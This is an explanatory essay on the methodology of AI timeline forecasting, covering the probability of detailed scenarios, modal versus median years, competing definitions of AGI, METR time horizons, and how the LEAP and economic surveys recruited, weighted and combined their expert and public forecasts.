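Detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. Suppose each detail in a story has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. A story with one such detail has an 80% chance of being entirely right. With five, the chance falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the story is probably wrong somewhere even though each detail is likely to be right. With ten, the chance falls to about 11%.

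The details of a story are rarely independent. Faster AI research might make an arms race more likely, for instance, so a story that includes both could be more probable than the product of their separate probabilities. But a story can never be more probable than its least probable detail, so the probability of this one can't exceed 80%. If some details tend to prevent others, it could be well below 33%.

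Writing one period at a time can also lead writers to miss the most likely story, because the most likely next step does not always lead to it. For example, there might be a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone and a 40% chance that they step in. If leaving them alone could lead to three equally likely outcomes, each of those stories has a probability of 20%. If stepping in can lead to only one outcome, that story has a probability of 40%, but a writer who always chose the more likely step would miss it. Rewriting the whole story, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, gives writers a chance to notice such cases.

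Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that *AI 2027* depicts only one of many possible futures. They argue that working out the whole picture helps them notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. The OECD's classes are much harder to prove wrong because together they range from a standstill to AI that surpasses people. Readers can check each detail of *AI 2027*, which is a fairer test than whether the entire story comes true.

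### The most likely year and the median year

The title *AI 2027* led some journalists to report that the AI Futures Project team was confident that AGI, or a similar milestone, would arrive in 2027. The team responded in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. When they published the story, 2027 was their modal year, the year in which they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median dates, by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began, but it moved to 2028 before publication.

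The most likely year can come before the median because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive decades from now, or never. A forecaster in early 2025 might have given probabilities like these:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 48% | – |

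Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, no chance of arriving earlier, and at most a 12% chance of arriving in any single later year. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2030 or later, and the forecaster sees a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

Confusing the two measures can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds more than they have. According to the AI Futures Project, The Guardian and several other news outlets compared the old modal year with a result from the team's newer model. The team's forecasts had moved later, but this comparison exaggerated the change. With the same kind of comparison, a newspaper could report that the forecaster in the table had moved from 2027 to 2029, even if none of the probabilities had changed.

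The newer figure was also not quite a median, because it came from running the model with every input set to its median value, which can give a different answer from the median of the model's results. Suppose two independent obstacles each have a 60% chance of causing no delay to AGI and a 40% chance of causing a five-year delay, and the delays add up. Each obstacle's median delay is zero, so running the model with median inputs would show no delay. But the chance that neither obstacle causes a delay is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so the median total delay is five years.

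## What counts as human-level performance

"Human-level" AI could mean AI that does most jobs as well as a typical worker, or AI that outperforms the best expert at every job. Surveys have used definitions close to each extreme, so forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can give very different dates for human-level AI.

A complete definition specifies which people AI has to match, which tasks it has to do, how much it may cost, how reliable it has to be, and whether the comparison is with people in 2025 or in some other year. Most definitions leave out at least one of these.

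### The main definitions

Müller and Bostrom used high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to mean AI able to do "most human professions" no worse than "a typical human" would. They coined the term because respondents might associate existing ones, such as AGI, with particular groups or opinions.

The AI Impacts surveys kept the term HLMI but redefined it. Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked separately about "full automation of labor", which they defined in terms of every occupation instead of every task. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents nevertheless expected full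 automation decades later than HLMI, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions.

For LEAP's eighth round, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, it must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

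The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces the term AGI with more specific milestones. One is the Automated Coder, a system that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. A system qualifies if such a company, in the present day, could replace all its human coders with it and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The company may use at most 5% of its computing power to run the system.

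A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the company's researchers as well. Its "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, must be as good as if every researcher at the company matched the best one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the milestone more simply, as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. This standard is somewhat higher, since a company's best researcher may not be among the world's best.

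The AI Futures Project's closest equivalent to AGI is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US.

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | Cost limit | Reliability | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
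| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | "Human workers" | Every task | Cheaper than people | Not stated | Not stated |
| Full automation of labor | "Human workers" | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Not stated | Not stated |
| AGI, LEAP's eighth round | A 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 5 times human labor | Not stated | 2025 |
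| Automated Coder | The company's coders, without AI | All coding at an AI company | 5% of the company's computing power | Indirect | "Present day" |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Researchers as good as the company's best | All AI research and development | 1% of computing power for research, 5% for coding | Indirect | "Present day" |
| TED-AI | Top experts | 95% of remote US jobs | Half of US computing power for AI, for any tenth of the jobs | Not stated | "Present day" |

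The definitions of the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher require reliability indirectly, because these systems have to keep a whole company productive. A coder whose mistakes took days to fix would slow the company down, however good the rest of its code was.

### Which people AI has to match

One expert wrote to Müller and Bostrom that it was unclear what a "typical human" was. The objection is fair, because a typical member of the public would make a poor architect, and an AI could outperform that person and still be useless to an architecture firm. Most respondents presumably thought of a typical architect instead. The phrase "better than human workers" in the AI Impacts surveys is similarly unclear, since it could mean better than the average worker or better than the best.

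The choice of definition can shift forecast dates by decades. Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, who expected AI to pass a third-grade school exam by 2030 and to do Nobel-quality research by 2045. In their own survey, they asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take 30 years or less.

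How hard it is for an AI to be "better than the best human" at a job depends on how many people do that job. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. The 90th percentile is 1.3 standard deviations above average in an occupation of any size, so it is a more consistent standard.

The AI Futures Project says a superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Because professions differ in size, the project imagines that everyone who took the SATs, the US college admission tests, had trained for the profession in question. Small and large professions then have the same pool of people.

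Even the 90th percentile can mean either being better overall than 90% of accountants or being at the 90th percentile on each task separately. Suppose accountants do ten equally important kinds of task, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at the others. Someone at the 90th percentile overall would then be at only about the 66th percentile on a typical task, because few people are excellent at everything. The difference is smaller in practice because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, but LEAP's AGI is still easier to reach if the standard is a person at the 90th percentile overall.

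Applying any percentile requires data about individual people, which tests of AI often lack. For example, 189 residents of the US and UK answered the questions in *ReliabilityBench*, which cover subjects such as simple arithmetic and geography, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the dataset contains no information about individual participants. Researchers can therefore compare AI with the group as a whole, but not with its top 10% or with people who have a particular education.

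### Which tasks, and how many of them

Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" could mean more than half of all professions, or professions that together employ more than half of workers. If AI could do 60 out of 100 professions, but those 60 employed only 20% of workers, it would have reached HLMI in the first sense but not the second.

Broader wording can also lead more people to say that machines will never reach human level. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants said machines would never "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". When their own survey asked when HLMI would become as likely as not, only 4% of respondents said never. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but someone can easily believe that machines will do most jobs and still doubt that they will ever have every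 aspect of human intelligence.

The definitions also differ on physical work. If no robot could repair plumbing, AI could still meet LEAP's definition of AGI, but not the AI Impacts surveys' definition of HLMI.

Under LEAP's definition, AGI exists only once AI meets the standard in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. But within each occupation, AI can fall short on up to 10% of tasks, regardless of how many hours they take. If a lawyer's job consists of 20 tasks, AI could fail at two of them, such as arguing in court and negotiating with the other side, and those two might take up half of the lawyer's week. Law firms could therefore still need plenty of lawyers after AGI arrives.

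The Forecasting Research Institute gives a second definition in a footnote to the same post, where AGI arrives in the first year that a commercial system outperforms the best humans on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best humans, but it drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation.

An AI system could meet either definition without meeting the other. If there were 100 occupations with ten tasks each, a system that beat the best humans at everything except one occupation's tasks would succeed at 99% of tasks, which is surely a "vast majority". It would still fail the definition in the main text, because it falls short in that occupation. A system at the 95th percentile on every task would meet the definition in the main text, provided it was cheap enough, but not the one in the footnote.

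The definition in the main text is much more specific and appears with the results, so panelists probably saw that version. If they saw the other one, the results apply to a different milestone, and it is hard to say whether that milestone would come earlier or later.

### What AI may cost, and whose work it has to beat

Suppose a consultant charges $1,000 for a report and an AI system can write a better one for $3,000. The system is too expensive to count as HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, but it is well within LEAP's limit of five times the human cost, or $5,000. This difference may not last long. If running costs halved every year, a system at LEAP's limit would match the human cost in about 2.3 years.

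The budgets for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are shares of a company's computing power, which may be unrelated to what the coders and researchers earned. A company with enough computing power could have an Automated Coder that costs more than the coders it replaced. Such budgets make sense for predicting how fast AI companies will progress, since these companies may care more about speed than about wages, but they would be a poor guide to whether an ordinary business will replace its programmers.

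It matters which year's workers AI is compared with, because workers can use AI too. An accountant in 2035 who has the latest AI system can do at least as well as the system by submitting its answer unchanged. Taken literally, "better than human workers" is therefore impossible to achieve if the workers can use the same AI. The AI Impacts surveys specify "unaided machines", which rules out people helping the machines but doesn't rule out workers using AI.

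LEAP avoids this problem by using the standards of 2025, although many professionals already used AI by then. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder by comparison with people who don't use AI at all. Neither approach shows whether people will still be worth hiring in 2035, when they will have better tools than they did in 2025.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of tasks in human working time, does not require a single threshold for human-level ability. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has since updated the tasks and the calculations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method used for most of 2026:

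1. METR collected about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A computer can check whether each attempt succeeded.
2. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks as quickly as they could. METR used the geometric mean of the successful times, which for one hour and four hours is two hours. Where it had no reliable times, it relied on estimates.
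3. The AI model attempted each task several times, usually six or eight, and either passed or failed each time.
4. METR fitted a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve reaches 50%.

The formula for the curve, which METR (2026) explains in more detail, is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

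Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For the chance to be 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so the task has to be shorter than the model's 50% time horizon.

The difference can be large. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the METR results quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply that β is about 0.81, which gives the rest of the curve:

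| Time the task takes a professional | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

By the same formula, GPT-5's 99% time horizon would be about 30 seconds, so a description such as "AI can do two-hour tasks" depends heavily on the success rate. METR does not publish 99% time horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

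A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system spends on them. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks in the mixed group.

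Because of the curve's shape, a model's 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes, and such failures flatten the curve. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length and, for a strong model, 50% at a longer one. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

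The choice of tasks mattered even more. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced the model's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7 hours. The model had done especially well on a few public tasks, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

Doubling a time horizon also doesn't represent the same improvement at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

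### What time horizons leave out

The professionals METR hired had about five years of relevant experience on average but had never seen the projects. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so an AI system with a two-hour time horizon may not be able to replace two hours of that employee's work.

People also fail some of the tasks. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures would lengthen the time horizons by 28% to 47%. So a 50% success rate could be closer to human performance than it looks, at least on tasks that many professionals fail.

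Time horizons vary widely between fields. METR (2026) reported in January that those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a model that can handle two-hour software tasks would manage screen-based tasks of only one to three minutes. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

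Even within software and AI research, the test tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison could exaggerate the difference, because Naam's estimates are extrapolations and the companies may judge success differently from METR.

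Some of the tasks METR added in November 2026 are more open-ended, a change the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed, according to Newsroom America. This should make the measure more realistic, but an automatic check alone is not enough to judge open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their update that AI's abilities "are getting harder to measure".

No particular time horizon marks when AI reaches human level. If AI eventually outperforms people at software tasks of any length, its time horizon will be infinite, and steady doubling would never make it infinite. This is one reason the AI Futures Project allowed for doublings that get faster. It also had to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

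### What changes when AI has to be right every time

A test of easy questions shows how much a reliability requirement can matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

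The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when they had four tries and needed only one success. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and variants of the same question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. If the standard for human-level performance were 95%, all five would meet it on a single try, but none would if they had to be consistent.

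Arithmetic explains much of the drop. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it has an 89% chance of getting four in a row right and a 61% chance of getting 16. In practice, errors cluster on questions that are hard for the model, which makes long runs of correct answers more likely than this. In the exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

People would lose points under such a rule too. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. At the higher rate, a person would get 16 answers in a row right about 85% of the time. Comparing AI's consistency with a human score from a single try would therefore be unfair to AI.

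The exam also doesn't measure how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. Models would presumably make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to "outperform" professionals but has no rule about consistency. Suppose an AI system handles 97 out of 100 insurance claims better than a 90th-percentile professional and makes a serious mistake in each of the other three. Its work might well be better on average, but an insurer could still prefer the professional. Panelists would have to decide for themselves whether this counts as outperforming.

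### When LEAP's panel expects AGI

The median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. These answers imply about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050 (80% × 50%).

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming the panel does agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are about 20% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

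These results are only approximate, because the median for each question can come from a different person. Three imaginary experts show the problem:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

The medians of the first two answers are 80% and 50%, as on the LEAP panel. Multiplying those medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 27%. If B and C swapped their answers to the second question, both medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would rise to 48%. To get the correct figure, researchers have to multiply each expert's answers first and then take the median.

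The AI Futures Project expects similar abilities much sooner. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An earlier date is unsurprising for this milestone because it covers only AI research. But they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

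The definitions can't explain such a large gap. TED-AI has to match top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals, which makes it harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. It is also allowed to fall short in 5% of remote jobs and to cost more, but these allowances would hardly bring it about more than a decade sooner.

Timing explains part of the difference. The panel answered in April and May, before METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence. The panelists also had to allow for deliberate slowdowns and for the time it might take most of them to agree that AGI exists. The rest of the gap probably reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

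## Who is asked and how their answers are combined

LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does, so it matters who those experts are. Murphy and colleagues looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. Their first three surveys drew 339 experts in four groups:

- 76 computer scientists, mainly highly cited researchers, professors and lead authors of top-rated conference papers
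- 76 people in the AI industry, mainly contributors to leading models and technical staff at well-funded companies
- 68 economists, including specialists in technology and growth, members of a panel of prominent US economists, and people who attended conferences on the economics of AI
- 119 policy researchers, mostly from think tanks

Invitees could also recommend other experts. Such referrals can fill a panel with like-minded colleagues, so LEAP's organizers asked each invitee to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

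The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had already worked on long projects for FRI.

Karger and colleagues recruited similar groups for their economic survey, but asked for far more of their time:

| Group | LEAP: people | LEAP: pay per survey | LEAP: median time per survey | Economic survey: people | Economic survey: pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
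| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes | 121 | $100 an hour |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes | 38 | $60 an hour |
| Public | About 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes | 401 | $30 or $40 in total |

Based on the median recorded times, LEAP paid its experts about $227 an hour and its superforecasters about $56. The real rates are lower because the timer stopped whenever participants left the page to look something up. LEAP also offers prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

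Few experts were willing to spend about eight hours on the economic survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished. They removed 26 who did not meet their criteria, which left 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Of the 54 superforecasters invited, 38 took part. On LEAP's lists, about 11% of policy researchers completed at least one survey, compared with 3.5% of industry professionals.

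### Correcting for people who don't reply

When so few people reply, those who do may have unusual opinions. Researchers call the resulting error nonresponse bias. They often know something about the people who didn't reply, such as their age or employer, and can use this to adjust the results.

In LEAP, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of them work on risks from AI. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose employer had received funding connected to the movement or whose work focused on AI safety.

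To restore the original proportions, each respondent with such ties has to count as half a person (14/28), and everyone else as about 1.19 people (86/72). If the first group gave rapid progress a 40% chance on average and the others gave it 20%, the unweighted average would be 25.6%. The weighted average would be 22.8%:

unweighted: 0.28 × 40% + 0.72 × 20% = 25.6%

weighted: 0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 20% = 22.8%

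Murphy and colleagues used raking to match several characteristics at once, including age, experience, gender, continent and education. This method adjusts the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and so on. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the process repeats until all the proportions are about right. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, and raking raised their share to 16%.

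These adjustments made little difference to LEAP's results. The typical expert forecast did not change, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the experts' answers were spread).

The economists who answered the survey were younger and less experienced than those invited, and only 35% lived in North America, compared with 55% of invitees. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and continent, which lowered the forecasts of economic growth somewhat. It also made the forecasts of how many people will work more extreme, sometimes by a fairly large amount. They did not reweight the other groups, so those results describe only the people who answered.

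### What reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting works only if the people who reply are similar to the people they stand in for. Suppose half of the invited economists expect rapid progress, and 10% of them reply because they find the subject exciting, while only 5% of the others reply. Two-thirds of the respondents would then expect rapid progress. If these proportions are the same among young and old economists, and among Americans and Europeans, weighting by age and continent would not reduce the error.

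Weighting also works badly when a group has very few respondents. Very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, made up 11% of the economists on Karger and colleagues' list, but only two of them are in the final sample of 69. To restore their share, each of the two would have to be counted almost four times. One unusual answer could then shift the result noticeably, and two people are too few to represent famous economists.

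Weights also cannot make up for people who were never on the list. Murphy and colleagues' list is reasonable, but one with more people from hospitals, factories or schools might produce different forecasts of how quickly AI will spread. Murphy and colleagues also chose to give each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, although industry professionals made up 36% of the original invitees and policy researchers only 16%. The average expert forecast therefore depends partly on decisions about whom to invite and how much weight to give each group.

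The sample of the public may also be unrepresentative, even though it is weighted to match the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and political party. Most Americans would not spend weeks on a forecasting project for modest pay, and those who do may well follow the news more closely than other people do.

### Medians and averages

Both surveys report the median answer for quantities such as the share of work hours in which people use AI. The median is a good choice because a few extreme answers barely affect it. If five people forecast 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 90%, the median is 15%, while the average is 28%, higher than four of the five forecasts.

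Medians cause trouble when the answers have to add up to 100%, as these three imaginary forecasts show:

| Forecaster | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 23% | 100% |

Both surveys report averages for the three scenarios, which differ slightly from the medians. For example, LEAP's experts gave rapid progress an average chance of 23%, while the median answer was 20%.

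Researchers can also combine forecasters' whole probability distributions instead of single numbers. They estimate a curve for each person and average the curves to get a pooled distribution. This reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement among people, so it is usually wider than a typical individual forecast. For work hours in 2030, the median expert put the middle half of the probability between 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution lies between 7.3% and 34.6%.

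A pooled distribution represents the range of opinion fairly, but it is often too wide to be the best forecast. If one expert expects a value between 10% and 20% and another expects one between 20% and 30%, pooling gives a range of 10% to 30%. Taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends gives 15% to 25%. When the experts have useful but different evidence, this narrower range makes better use of what they know, because the truth is probably somewhere near 20%. Karger and colleagues therefore use medians for their main results and pooled distributions to study disagreement.

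### Uncertainty and disagreement

Pooled distributions also let researchers measure how much of the total variation comes from each source. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it splits neatly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecaster's distribution + variance of the forecasters' means

In a simplified version of the example above, the first expert thinks that 10% and 20% are equally likely, and the second thinks the same of 20% and 30%:

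| | Possible values | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% or 20% | 15% | 25 |
| Second expert | 20% or 30% | 25% | 25 |
| Pooled | 10%, 20%, 20% or 30% | 20% | 50 |

The average variance within the experts' forecasts is 25. Their means, 15% and 25%, are each 5 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between the experts is also 25. Uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total variance.

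This is very close to what Murphy and colleagues found. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance was within forecasters and 51% was between them. Even if the experts agreed on their central estimates, about half of the variance would remain. Someone who consulted only one expert would also miss about half of the variance.

The balance between each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. For the share of work hours assisted by AI, individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 but 53% for 2030. Individual experts' uncertainty grew for the later date, but disagreement between them grew faster.

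Among the public, each forecaster's own uncertainty made up only 37% of the variance, so members of the public disagreed more with one another, relative to how unsure each of them was. Some of this disagreement may be real and some may come from careless answers or misread questions, but the calculation cannot separate the two.

### Asking once, asking again and letting people compare answers

A survey that runs only once can be short and reach many people, as the AI Impacts surveys did, but changes from one survey to the next are harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues note that the median predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between two AI Impacts surveys about a year apart. ChatGPT was released between the two, so many researchers probably did change their minds, but some of the shift could come from a different mix of respondents.

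LEAP avoids this by keeping the same panel, but people can lose interest and drop out. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, and by another 4% in the third. If people who think AI is overhyped leave, the average forecast will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, participants also answer more than once, but the aim is for them to learn from each other. They give their forecasts anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise them. An economist might learn about a recent advance in robotics, or a computer scientist might learn how slowly factories replaced steam engines with electric motors.

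People in a Delphi panel may move toward the group's answer simply because it is the group's. If the two experts in the last table both shifted their means to 20% and remained as unsure as before, the pooled variance would fall from 50 to 25. The pooled forecast would look much more certain, though neither expert had learned anything about AI. Combining many forecasts works best when people make their errors independently, and Delphi gives up some of that independence so that people can share information.

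LEAP falls in between. Participants answer separately and can edit their forecasts only for a short time, but they can compare their answers with the panel's once FRI publishes the results. When FRI repeats a question a year later, those results may influence the new answers.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. A few months earlier, LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance by 2050 on a similar question.

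AIRO can cover many more outcomes and dates than a survey because AI models don't get tired, and FRI can update it whenever the news changes. But it used only four models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. They presumably learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. For 2050, their forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, three of the models must have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%. Agreement among such similar models is weaker evidence than agreement among three experts who reached their conclusions separately.

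On questions about the near future, the best AI systems are now about as good as excellent human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

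Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Combining forecasts cancels out errors only if the errors point in different directions, and many weak forecasters can outweigh a few good ones. This is also a reason for human surveys to choose participants carefully instead of recruiting as many as possible.

A second comparison is more controversial. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results date from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment earns its income from superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome,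 but the objection is sound because superforecasters who work in teams and follow the news would probably do better.

Another weakness of the test is that, for some questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined results for 527 forecasters, most of which were presumably AI systems, and found none that had clearly beaten the price they were given. A good score on those questions may show only that a forecaster knows when not to change the market's forecast.

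Forecasts for 2030 also differ from the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which all concerned events that would be settled within about five months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that there is much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast long-term or very unusual events. In the essay's example, one AI system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040. A second AI system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know for years whether any of these forecasts was right.

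For now, AI forecasts are most useful as a cheap addition to surveys. An AI system can forecast hundreds of outcomes every week, but researchers still have to ask economists to find out what they believe.

### How answers differ between groups

LEAP's experts generally expect faster progress than the public does. The median expert thought AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 50% for the median member of the public. The median forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI was 18% among experts and 10% among the public.

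Lack of effort does not seem to explain the difference. Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of the public into two equal groups by their accuracy on earlier forecasts. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable on half of the AI forecasts. On the rest, the more accurate group predicted less progress than the other group slightly more often than it predicted more progress.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster thought robotaxis would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert said 20%. The exception was medicine, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales of recently approved US drugs by 2040, compared with 25% for experts.

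The four groups of experts gave similar answers, although economists are often thought to be more skeptical than technologists. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. But each group had fewer than 120 people, so the survey could easily have missed moderate differences.

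The average chances of the three scenarios varied more between surveys:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, LEAP | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, economic survey | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters, economic survey | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public, economic survey | 41% | 41% | 18% |

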